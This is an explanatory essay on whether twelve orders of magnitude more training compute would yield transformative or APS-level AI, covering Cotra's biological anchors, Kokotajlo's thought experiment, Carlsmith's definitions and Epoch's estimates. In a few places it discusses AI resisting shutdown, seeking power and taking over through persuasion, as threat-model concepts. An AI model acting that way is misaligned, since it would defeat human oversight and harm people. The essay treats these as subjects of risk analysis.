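# Would Twelve Orders of Magnitude More Training Compute Produce Advanced Agentic AI?

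## The question and the quantities in it

Many forecasts of advanced AI depend on an estimate of how much computation it would take to train such a system with existing methods. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo turned that estimate into a thought experiment in which developers have the algorithms and ideas of 2020 but a trillion times more computing power to train models. He asked how likely they would be to produce AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

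Kokotajlo's own answer was 90%, and later 80 to 90%. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had already built the forecasting model behind the question in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), and Kokotajlo read her probabilities as an answer of about 50%. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith said 65%. All of these are shaky personal degrees of belief. When Cotra announced her work as a *Draft report on AI timelines*, she cautioned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

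Kokotajlo estimates that someone who goes from 50% to 80% confidence that twelve orders of magnitude would be enough, and changes nothing else in Cotra's model, should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050.

Carlsmith's 65% is also the probability of something slightly different. Cotra and Kokotajlo had in mind transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of an industrial revolution. Carlsmith estimated the chance of what he calls an APS system, which is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic situation. A system could fit one description but not the other, so some of the difference between his number and Kokotajlo's may have nothing to do with compute.

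### Counting compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Forecasters count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s is a speed, measured in operations per second.) Because the totals are so large, forecasters write them as powers of ten, with 1e23 meaning a 1 followed by 23 zeros. A factor of ten is an order of magnitude (OOM). The baseline here is the largest training runs of 2020, which used roughly 1e23 FLOP. The labels +6 and +12 mean six and twelve orders of magnitude above that baseline.

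| Training run | Training compute | Multiple of the 2020 level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020 | 3.14e23 FLOP | about 1 |
| +6 | about 1e29 FLOP | a million |
| +12 | about 1e35 FLOP | a trillion |

Using GPT-3's exact total instead of the round 1e23 would triple the last two figures, but no one's probability estimates are precise enough for that to matter.

The scale is logarithmic, so a run at +6 is halfway up it but uses only a millionth of the compute of a run at +12. One step, an order of magnitude, is slightly more than the gap between GPT-3 and Google's language model PaLM. PaLM took about 2.5e24 FLOP to train, eight times GPT-3's total, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

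### Why the techniques stay at 2020

The question holds techniques fixed at their 2020 level because Cotra splits her forecast into two estimates, not because anyone in the debate expected progress to stop. She first estimates how much compute a transformative model would need with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. She then estimates when a developer could afford that much, given better algorithms, cheaper hardware and bigger budgets. The first estimate is a compute requirement distribution, which assigns probabilities to many possible amounts, from not much more than the training runs of 2020 used to far more than is practical.

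Kokotajlo describes growing compute as moving the world rightward along the distribution, and new knowledge as shifting the whole distribution to the left. If the requirement already assumed future discoveries, a forecaster who then added algorithmic progress would count that progress twice.

The +12 figure is a point on a curve, not a plan for a training run, and Kokotajlo did not expect anyone to get near 1e35 physical operations soon. It matters because someone who is confident that +12 would be enough has to spread that confidence over all the amounts up to +12, and some of it will probably fall on amounts that real developers can reach.

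In Kokotajlo's story, a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Everyone in the field, from graduate students to DeepMind, then has five years to use the faster machines. Kokotajlo treats the chance that this produces something transformative as the same as the chance that a single run of 1e35 FLOP with 2020 techniques would. The first chance should be a bit higher, because five years of experiments on such machines would very likely turn up techniques that nobody had in the real 2020.

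Carlsmith had a related worry about the phrase "today's techniques". It might rule out only new breakthroughs, or it might also rule out the routine work of gathering data, building up teams and learning from unglamorous results. A reader who takes it the second way should give a lower probability.

### What the compute is supposed to produce

Transformative AI is any AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution, regardless of how the AI works internally. Cotra narrows this to a "transformative model", a single trained model that would have such an impact if many copies of it were running, because she can estimate how much compute training one model would take.

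Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, focuses on what he calls APS systems. APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware, and a system has to meet all three conditions.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, done at a high level, give significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, political and military strategy, hacking and persuasion. The system need not match people at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith deliberately set this threshold low, and he says it includes some systems that might not be very threatening.

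Agentic planning means that the system has objectives, uses a model of the world to work out plans for reaching them, and then carries those plans out. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. He does not require any particular algorithm, but the system must come close enough to using a causal model to pick actions for their outcomes that an observer can predict its behavior by assuming it does so. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, qualifies. A thermostat does not, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it writes the plan to promote one of its objectives.

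A system has strategic awareness if the models it uses to plan represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it would use that knowledge when planning. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

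A system can meet the definition of APS without ever seeking power. Carlsmith considers in a separate step of his argument whether APS systems would seek power in ways nobody intended.

The two targets differ because AI might transform the world without any APS system. Carlsmith expects a wide variety of systems that lack planning or strategic awareness, and he grants that they may have large impacts. Translating languages and classifying proteins, for instance, did not seem to him to require either. Skunkworks, one of the projects Kokotajlo imagines, is a huge automated search through engineering designs that tests each design in simulation. It could conceivably be transformative. Carlsmith was skeptical of it partly because it does not aim at APS systems in particular.

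Conversely, a system that hacks better than any human, makes plans and understands what power is good for would count as APS on its first day of operation, even if the economy had not changed. We therefore cannot determine by logic alone which of the two is more likely at a given amount of compute.

### Training horizon, task horizon and forecast date

The word "horizon" has unrelated meanings in this literature, and it is easy to apply a number that belongs to one meaning to another by mistake.

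The training horizon is how long a model must act before a training example provides feedback on its performance. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length and measures it in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human would in one second (three or four words, for a model that reads text).

Cotra's example of a short horizon is a model that handles customer-service calls. Even if the model had to finish a call to learn anything, the horizon would be only a few minutes. Cotra guessed that it would be much shorter, because much of the training goes into producing sensible English, and the next word already provides feedback on that. A model that learned to run a company purely from how the company fared would need years to get each piece of feedback.

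In Cotra's formula, compute is proportional to the training horizon, so if feedback takes a hundred times longer to arrive, training needs a hundred times more compute. She thought horizons from one subjective second to several subjective years were plausible for a transformative model, and she called this her biggest source of uncertainty. According to Epoch AI, her short horizons run up to 1,000 subjective seconds (about 17 minutes), medium ones up to a million (about 12 days) and long ones up to a billion (about 32 years).

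The task horizon, by contrast, is a property of a finished model. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. As METR's David Rein explains in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), this means that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours, not that it worked for five hours.

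A long task horizon does not mean that an AI can replace an employee. METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a human, so it would be unclear whether even an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project.

Training horizon and task horizon are related, and METR lists Cotra's report among earlier work on its own measure, but the two numbers need not match. A model could learn mostly from predicting the next word and still complete tasks that take people hours. Carlsmith put 35% on reaching APS systems, within 1e35 FLOP, by scaling up and fine-tuning systems trained on short horizons. That would require task horizon to become much longer than training horizon.

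The third meaning is the date by which a forecaster expects something to happen. Carlsmith put about 65% on APS systems becoming possible and financially feasible before 2070. He gave the same number for +12, but this is a coincidence. His 2070 estimate includes techniques invented in the meantime and counts only systems that are financially feasible, whereas his +12 estimate has no date, assumes 2020 techniques and leaves out cost. Cotra's model also gives dates only after she adds her projections for algorithms, prices and spending. Epoch AI summarizes the resulting probability of transformative AI as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

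### Scaling laws and effective compute

The idea that compute alone could produce advanced agentic AI rests largely on neural scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A scaling law relates a model's loss to its size, its data or its training compute. Loss measures prediction error. For a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually comes next.

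Loss is usually modeled as a power of compute, L ∝ C^(−b), so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a trillion times more lowers it to about a quarter of its starting value. This assumes that the curve holds over the whole range, and it ignores the minimum loss set by the inherent unpredictability of text.

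The formula predicts only loss. It has no term for writing a working program or negotiating a contract, so deciding what a model could do at a quarter of GPT-3's loss takes a separate judgment. Kokotajlo and Carlsmith disagreed on a similar question, whether the superb text predictors at the end of the curve would be APS systems. Both thought the scaling trends of the GPT models would probably continue for at least the next few orders of magnitude.

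Some forecasters are more hopeful about this last step. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues against the common view that AI progress is inherently unpredictable, and argues that it may be possible to predict capabilities. That may be right, but doing so also requires separate evidence that ties loss to performance on real tasks.

Cotra also uses a scaling law, but for the more modest purpose of turning a guess about the size of a transformative model into a guess about the compute needed to train it. Her law gives the amount of training data a model needs for its number of parameters, which are the adjustable values that training sets.

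Developers have moved beyond 2020 techniques, so comparing their progress with the thought experiment requires converting physical compute to effective compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a newer algorithm gets the same result as a 2020 algorithm with a tenth of the operations, a run of 1e26 FLOP counts as 1e27 in 2020 terms. Cotra made this conversion in her report, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts. She relied heavily on a study of computer vision that found a 44-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2018, or about 1.6 orders of magnitude. She assumed that efficiency would grow more slowly in the future, doubling every two to three years, or gaining between 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade.

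The conversion is straightforward when a new method does an old task with less compute. It is less clear when the new method does something that 2020 methods could not do at any realistic scale. Such a method may be equivalent to little extra compute on the old tasks but many orders of magnitude more on the new one, so no single conversion factor applies to both. Two people could therefore agree on the physical compute used in every training run since 2020 and still disagree by orders of magnitude about how far the field has moved toward +12.

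## Cotra: even odds at about twelve orders of magnitude

When Cotra wrote her report, nobody had trained a transformative model, so she couldn't measure how much computation training one takes. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for ways to count the computation behind it. There are several defensible ways, such as counting what a single brain does while a child grows up, what every animal brain did over evolution, or what it would take to train a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. Cotra turned these ideas into six hypotheses, which she calls biological anchors, gave each a probability distribution, and mixed the distributions.

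Most of the weight, and most of the mathematics, is in the three anchors that use neural networks.

### From the brain to a training run

Cotra starts with the brain's computing speed, for which her central estimate is about 1e15 FLOP per second. She thought the AI architectures of 2020 were less efficient than the brain, so she centers her distribution for a transformative model ten times higher, at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second.

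She then needs the number of parameters. Each time a neural network processes an input (a forward pass), it uses each parameter in a roughly fixed number of operations, which Cotra puts between 1 and 100 for typical networks. She guesses that a transformative model working at human speed would make between 0.1 and 10 forward passes per second. Several human rates fall in that range. A synapse in the brain fires about 0.1 to 2 times a second, people read about four words a second, and the fastest human reactions take about a tenth of a second, which is equivalent to ten per second.

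Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 1e16 FLOP per second would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra expects researchers to keep the parameter count low, because a smaller model needs less data, and she settles on about 3e14. That is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain and about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3 has.

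In the 2020 report, Cotra uses a scaling law to estimate how many training samples a model needs from its number of parameters. The number of samples grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 times the samples. Cotra took this exponent largely from work on language models by Jared Kaplan and colleagues.

The training horizon sets how long each sample lasts, and the developer has to pay for all the computation in that time. The full formula is:

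Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, H is the training horizon in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The exponent α is 0.8, and K is a constant. The part in parentheses is the number of samples.

Cotra gets P by dividing F by about 30, so an error in F changes both the compute needed for each second and the number of samples. If F is ten times too high, the final estimate is about 63 times too high.

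### One model at three horizons

In the central model, F is 1e16 and P is 3e14. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the report's median data requirement as 22 trillion samples, which implies a K of roughly 60. That leaves only the horizon, for which the table uses the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of each of Cotra's three ranges.

| Training horizon | Midpoint | F × H × samples | Training compute |
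|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 1e16 × 32 × 2.2e13 | 7e30 FLOP |
| Medium | about 9 hours | 1e16 × 3.2e4 × 2.2e13 | 7e33 FLOP |
| Long | about 1 year | 1e16 × 3.2e7 × 2.2e13 | 7e36 FLOP |

The same brain-sized model takes a million times more compute to train at the long horizon than at the short one. In terms of the thought experiment, the short-horizon run needs just under +8 and the long-horizon run just under +14. Anyone who knew the right horizon could be fairly confident about whether +12 is enough, whatever they thought about the brain.

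Epoch AI gives the three anchors somewhat higher medians of 1e32, 3e34 and 1e37. The difference is largest for the lowest anchor, probably because Cotra ends her calculation with a correction that moves probability away from the lowest amounts of compute.

Cotra considered all three horizons plausible. She thought short-horizon networks could probably automate, or make much more efficient, more than 5% of the economically valuable work that people do. But a transformative model might also need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years, and reproducing those abilities might require feedback that arrives about as slowly. Such training would take far too long at human speed, so Cotra expected that the model would have to make thousands of forward passes per second.

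### How the mixture reaches 1e35

The lifetime anchor assumes that training takes as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32. That is about a billion seconds, so at 1e15 FLOP per second the total is 1e24 FLOP, about three times GPT-3's training run. Epoch AI gives the starting figure as 1e27, which presumably allows for machines being less efficient than brains. Cotra thought even this was much too low, because engineered devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts and because the figure implied a substantial chance that a system with the training compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, would already have been transformative.

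The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is under a billion. Such a model needs far fewer samples, but each one lasts years because evolution gets feedback one generation at a time.

The evolution anchor is the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumes that about 1e21 ancestors were alive at any given time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

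These are the medians and weights, as Epoch AI reports them:

| Anchor | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e32 FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | 1e33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e37 FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution | 1e41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | none | 10% |

The three anchors that require the least compute add up to 30%, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 60%, so the halfway point falls within that anchor. For a closer estimate, if each anchor is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the mixture puts about 49% of its probability at or below 1e35. Cotra's real curves have other shapes, but this hardly affects the result. With a standard deviation of 1.5 or 3 orders of magnitude, it stays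 between 47% and 50%, close to the 50% that Kokotajlo read off her distribution.

The same calculation puts only about 5% of the probability at or below 1e29, the +6 level, with a range of 4% to 8% across those spreads. Most of that 5% comes from the lifetime anchor, which Cotra thought unlikely to be right.

Cotra's date forecasts allow a rough check. She started from 1e17 FLOP per dollar in 2020 and assumed that compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency would each double about every two and a half years. On those trends, a run equivalent to 1e29 FLOP with 2020 techniques would cost about $4 billion in 2030. If a developer would spend that much by then, her 8% probability of transformative AI before 2030 is another estimate of the same quantity, at the top of the range.

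The evolution anchor matters little here, although critics have paid it a lot of attention. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt converted the solar energy that reaches the Earth into FLOP at the efficiency of the human brain or the human body. They got upper limits of 6e40 and 2e40, slightly below Cotra's 1e41. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that 1e41 may instead be too low, because evolution needed an environment as well as brains, and simulating that environment might take more compute than simulating the animals. Either way the anchor stays far above 1e35, so neither argument changes the probability at +12.

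### What Cotra changed in 2022

Two years later Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Several of her reasons concern money and hardware. For instance, she had underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Others changed her estimate of the compute required, mostly by changing her view of the training horizon.

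In 2020 Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of machine learning research and engineering would be enough, because AI that speeds up AI development would soon lead to AI that can do the rest. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them.

Programming also suits short-horizon training unusually well. There is a huge amount of code to learn from, and Cotra noted that most of the reasoning behind a program shows up in the program. Much of the reasoning behind a biology experiment, by contrast, is left out of the published paper.

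The lower bar also removed her main reason for expecting long horizons. Cotra had thought that a transformative model must be able to learn difficult new skills quickly, as people do. The obvious way to train that ability is to have the model repeatedly learn whole skills from scratch. Each attempt is then a single sample that lasts as long as the skill takes to learn. This reasoning had raised her median horizon to several subjective hours.

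Cotra changed her mind because she no longer thought that the first transformative systems had to be efficient learners, though she still expected AI to learn efficiently eventually. She did not think anyone had found a way to train fast learners with less compute. Language models could pick up a pattern such as English-to-French translation from two examples, but she pointed out that a bilingual person would see that pattern at once, so the task involves no long learning process. She also dismissed EfficientZero, a game-playing system that others had cited as evidence of human-like learning, because it took a couple of hours per game to learn how the game worked, which a person grasps in perhaps 15 to 60 seconds.

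One commenter doubted the lower bar, arguing that frontier research also needs computing power for experiments, so replacing the human researchers might speed it up much less than Cotra supposed. If so, a good automated programmer might not be transformative, and some of the probability would shift back to longer horizons.

Cotra also gave significant weight to a new anchor, "GPT-N", which is roughly a language model scaled up to the size of a brain. Her old short-horizon anchor used an average horizon of about 32 subjective seconds, while a language model's horizon is about one second. Putting one second into the formula gives about 2e29 FLOP, barely above +6. Cotra expected the developer to follow text-prediction training with some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good results), but thought that this would need orders of magnitude less data.

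The 2e29 figure uses the 2020 scaling law, which has since been superseded. In 2022, DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla indicated that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters, and a commenter on Cotra's update put the best ratio at about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. A model with 3e14 parameters would then need about 1e16 tokens, raising the training compute from 2e29 to around 1e32 FLOP.

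Cotra accordingly counted Chinchilla as a reason for longer timelines. This puzzled some readers, because Chinchilla had shown developers how to get more from the same compute. Cotra reached this conclusion by fixing the model's size in advance, based on a comparison with the brain, and then asking how much data a model of that size should get. Someone who instead fixes a level of performance and asks how to reach it with the least compute will count Chinchilla as a reason for shorter timelines. I think the readers had a point, since developers care about what a model can do and have no reason to insist that it be as large as a brain.

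### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He thinks we can learn little about how much computation a machine needs from how much the brain uses, because machines will do the same work differently. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and also expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. By comparison, nobody could build an airplane in 1900 and many people could in 1920, and it would be odd to describe that change as a steady gain in efficiency.

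The wiki page *Bio Anchors* gives an example from the dispute. Suppose someone had to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power but only the technology of 2006. If algorithms double in efficiency about every three years, the extra compute should roughly make up for the missing decade. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to publish methods for training deep networks, and it is hard to believe that 16 times the compute would have made up for what they did not yet know.

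This example is directly relevant to the +12 question, which also holds techniques fixed, and it lowers the probability. Yudkowsky expected advanced AI sooner than Cotra did, but he thought people would find new methods, and the thought experiment allows only those of 2020. The example does not settle the matter, though, because a factor of a trillion is far larger than a factor of 16.

One reply is that Cotra's method gives a soft upper bound. Training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI, as Epoch AI notes, and if researchers find something better, transformative AI will arrive sooner. This is a good defense of her dates but a weaker one of her compute requirement, since a better method found in 2030 would not be evidence of what 2020 methods could do.

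A reviewer of *Draft report on AI timelines* defended the framework differently, arguing that it makes very few assumptions because people who distrust the anchors can put in their own distribution. Someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck, for example, can move most of the probability to very high amounts of compute. The reviewer is right, but concedes much of Yudkowsky's point. If the anchors are uninformative, the 50% probability at +12 orders of magnitude loses most of its support, even though the framework is still usable.

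Alexander judged that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had occurred by 2026. The closest was the move in 2024 to models that do more computation while answering, which he considered too small to count. But he gave Yudkowsky credit for the broader argument that AI would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it.

### Estimating the requirement without the brain

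In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which estimates how low a language model's loss must fall before people can no longer tell its work from an expert's. The method does not rely on biology.

It uses the scaling law from the Chinchilla work:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. (This α is unrelated to Cotra's.) E is the lowest achievable loss, set by the unpredictability of text. The amount by which L exceeds E measures how far the model's predictions are from the real statistics of human writing. The smaller this excess, the more text an ideal judge would have to read to detect the difference.

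Epoch AI connects this to real work with two guesses, both from polls of its own staff. The first is that a transformative model could fool a human judge for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, a range based on the length of a scientific paper. The second is that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge to detect the model, with a wide margin either way. The geometric mean of the first range is about 21,000 tokens, so an ideal judge would need about 400.

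With Epoch's central exponents, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, and compute divided optimally between the two, the excess loss falls as compute to the power −0.15. Twelve orders of magnitude would cut it by a factor of about 70, from the roughly 0.3 that the formula gives for GPT-3 to about 0.004. An ideal judge who wanted ten-to-one odds would then need to read a little over 500 tokens, slightly more than the 400 required. On this rough arithmetic, the central values put the compute required just below +12.

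This result is strikingly close to Cotra's median, even though it does not rely on comparisons with the brain. But it is very sensitive to the inputs. Epoch gives each exponent a standard deviation of 0.05, and if both were lower by that amount, the same 70-fold cut would take more than fourteen orders of magnitude more compute instead of twelve. The scaling law also describes ordinary internet text, whereas the target is scientific work. And the formula assumes training methods from 2022 or 2023, so the requirement with 2020 methods would be higher.

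Epoch does not treat the result as a best guess either, because imitating human writing almost perfectly is an inefficient way to produce good reasoning, and someone will probably find a better one. Epoch therefore cuts each estimate's logarithmic distance from 1e25 FLOP, the largest training run at the time, to five-sevenths of its original value, so a requirement of 1e35 becomes about 1e32. With that adjustment and faster assumed growth in spending and algorithms, the model gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, though Epoch warns that this is not its considered view.

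### Which inputs held up

Alexander's 2026 review is mostly favorable to Cotra. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. She didn't account for training runs getting longer, which was a smaller error. Her large error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she expected to be about 30% a year but was about 200% according to Epoch's data.

Alexander takes these comparisons from John Crox, who in 2025 checked a later model by Tom Davidson against Epoch's figures. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that Davidson used Cotra's method for the compute requirement. He also added the effect of AI on AI research. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 years at the actual rate. When Crox put the new figures into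 Davidson's model, the predicted date for human-level AI was around 2030.

The computer-vision study behind Cotra's estimate measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. She assumed slower progress than the study found because she expected a transformative task to be harder. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and AlexNet's task was easy. Cotra said she had spent less time on her assumed rate of progress than on any other input. The blogger nostalgebraist singled it out as a weak point, although his main complaint was that the forecast depended on Moore's law continuing.

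None of this is evidence about whether she was right about +12, because these inputs affect only her dates. Alexander thinks the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have left to go, but he admits this is a subjective impression.

Alexander offers one argument about the requirement itself. He concludes that the anchor based on a horizon of seconds is "ruled out" because METR finds that AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours, and these systems are not yet transformative. This confuses the task horizon, which is how long a task takes a person, with the training horizon, which is how long a model waits for feedback during training. Cotra's short-horizon anchor concerns a brain-sized model that gets feedback within seconds or minutes and is trained with around 1e32 FLOP in 2020 terms. Much smaller training runs have already produced systems that succeed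 at hour-long tasks, which does not count against the anchor and arguably supports it.

Alexander is more convincing when he says that the choice of anchors made little difference to the forecast. Using only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the dates, because its median is 3e34 and the other anchors in the table of weights lie on both sides of that figure.

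After the review appeared, a commenter named David Schneider-Joseph pointed out a problem with Cotra's allowance for machines being less efficient than the brain. Alexander had not heard the objection before and passed it on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated the shortfall at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. Her reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and the amount of computation a V100 graphics chip does per watt. Schneider-Joseph observed that most of these have little to do with the machine learning algorithms of 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

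If the efficiency allowance would be the same in any decade, part of a requirement meant to describe 2020 is not specific to that year, and it is unclear how much algorithmic progress since then should reduce it. Other parts of the formula do depend on the networks of the time, including the ratio of computation to parameters and the scaling law for data. Alexander asked whether everyone who had worked with the report had missed the point. The size of the allowance also matters, because the neural network anchors' estimates change by almost twice as many orders of magnitude as F does. Removing even the single order of magnitude between the brain's 1e15 and the model's 1e16 would lower each estimate by a factor of about 63, and the medium-horizon median would drop from 3e34 to about 5e32.

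## Kokotajlo: 80 to 90 percent at twelve orders of magnitude

Kokotajlo used Cotra's model, changing the settings in her spreadsheet to see how far each change moved the date of transformative AI. Some of his disagreements with her made little difference. For instance, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would fall more slowly than it had in the past. When Kokotajlo assumed that the old pace would certainly continue, her median date moved only from about 2050 to about 2045.

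The date moved much more when Kokotajlo changed the share of the compute requirement distribution below 1e35 FLOP, so he wrote about that disagreement and left out the smaller ones. He asked readers to picture what developers would build with 1e35 FLOP and judge whether it would be enough, instead of going through Cotra's anchors and arguing that they were too high.

Kokotajlo assumed that some amount of compute would be enough, because a large enough neural network can approximate any function and developers could always search for a better architecture. People disagree about whether a large but not absurd amount would be enough, and he proposed 1e35 FLOP as the dividing line. He suggested lowering it to 1e29 for groups where everyone is confident that 1e35 would be enough, and raising it to 1e41 for groups where everyone doubts it.

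### The story and its two questions

With the Compute Fairy's speed-up, DeepMind has 1e35 FLOP for AlphaStar instead of 1e23. Ordinary projects that really used about 1e20 FLOP now use 1e32, roughly 300 million times the compute used to train GPT-3. The speed-up has to be magic because the computation would otherwise need too much energy. Vasco Grilo, a commenter on the post, calculated that 1e35 FLOP would take nearly three times the electricity the world generated in 2022, even at the thermodynamic minimum, if each operation erases a million bits.

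Kokotajlo asked what AI projects people could build in this world and offered five of his own. He then asked how likely it was that transformative AI would appear by the end of 2020, and answered 90%. His inside view, based only on his own picture of the five projects, was 99%, but he took off nine points for unknown unknowns and for the judgment of people who disagreed with him. He could imagine all five failing only if transformative AI needed some special mental structure that could not be found without an enormous blind search.

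Readers who answered a poll attached to the post mostly agreed with Kokotajlo, which surprised him because he had expected many answers of 50% or lower. The poll is weak evidence, since the respondents had just read his case and chose to answer. He later lowered his own answer to about 80% after talking with skeptics, who raised possibilities such as a break in the scaling laws.

### OmegaStar

The first project is a much larger AlphaStar. The original had about 1e8 parameters, a tenth as many as a honeybee has synapses. Kokotajlo's version is ten million times bigger, with about as many parameters as a human brain has synapses. If it plays as much StarCraft as the original did, training it takes ten million times the compute, or 1e30 FLOP. He expects it to reach AlphaStar's level with less play, because larger models tend to learn more from the same amount of data.

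He then trains the network on the 30,000 games on Steam, an online store, and gives each game as much time as AlphaStar spent on StarCraft. He hopes it will pick up general skills that carry over from one game to another. He puts the total at 1e34 FLOP, a tenth of the budget, but 30,000 games at 1e30 FLOP each come to 3e34, or three tenths. Either way, there is compute left over, and he spends some of it on predicting text, images and video from the internet, and some on a chatbot that talks with billions of people and learns to keep them engaged.

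For the text training, Kokotajlo relied on an estimate by the writer Gwern Branwen that a brain-sized language model would predict words as well as a person after about 1e30 FLOP. Lukas Finnveden, who commented on a draft, found this odd because Branwen had taken GPT-3's score on a single test, in which a model guesses the last word of a passage, and assumed it would improve only as fast as word prediction in general, although it was improving much faster. Finnveden thought 1e30 FLOP might be enough if progress on such tests slowed to the general rate, and 1e27 if it continued at its actual rate, which would strengthen Kokotajlo's case.

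The game-playing part is less secure. It is well established that larger transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, need less data, but AlphaStar was not simply a transformer. Some people told Kokotajlo that a bigger network of AlphaStar's kind might perform worse, because the training signal can fade as it passes back through a very large network.

Cotra's scaling law also gives a higher figure than Kokotajlo's. Under that law, a network with ten million times the parameters needs about 400,000 times the data, and training on 30,000 games would supply only 30,000 times as much as AlphaStar had. Making up the difference would bring the total to about 4e35 FLOP, four times the budget. This assumes that AlphaStar had the right amount of data for its size, and a network might be transformative before it had learned all that its size allows. Still, training a brain-sized game player would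 take more compute than Kokotajlo's figure of a tenth of the budget.

A commenter on *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* argued that winning a game takes thousands of actions, while gaining power in the real world might take billions, with far more to perceive at each step. The commenter thought that correcting for both would bring the compute requirement back to something like Cotra's. Kokotajlo replied that practice on many games would give the system much of the ability it needs to carry out longer plans. He also thought it would not need to control robots, because it could gain power by persuading people, as politicians and chief executives do. However, the commenter's standard was a system that could take over, which is a higher bar than either transformative AI or an APS system.

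### Amp(GPT-7)

The second project has two stages. In the first, developers train "GPT-7", a transformer with 1e17 parameters, on 1e17 pieces of text, audio and video. Both numbers are almost six orders of magnitude above GPT-3's. Kokotajlo expected an increase of only four orders of magnitude in each to bring a model close to the best possible performance at predicting text and at the tasks in the original GPT-3 paper. He therefore thought GPT-7 should be superhuman at all of them.

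The "Amp" stands for amplification, which means combining many calls to a model to do more than one call can. Users write a library of small functions, each of which is a request to GPT-7, such as breaking a vague question into concrete ones or picking the most plausible item from a list. Larger functions call smaller ones. A fact-checker, for example, calls one function to split an article into paragraphs, another to extract the factual claims, another to write search queries, and another to compare the results with each claim. A function that writes articles can in turn call the fact-checker.

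Kokotajlo calls such an arrangement a bureaucracy. Developers train GPT-7 further on the library so that it can choose which functions to call and can write new ones. The most advanced bureaucracy runs in a continuous loop, taking in information, writing notes to itself, making plans and carrying them out. It might keep its goals in a text file that it passes from one call to the next.

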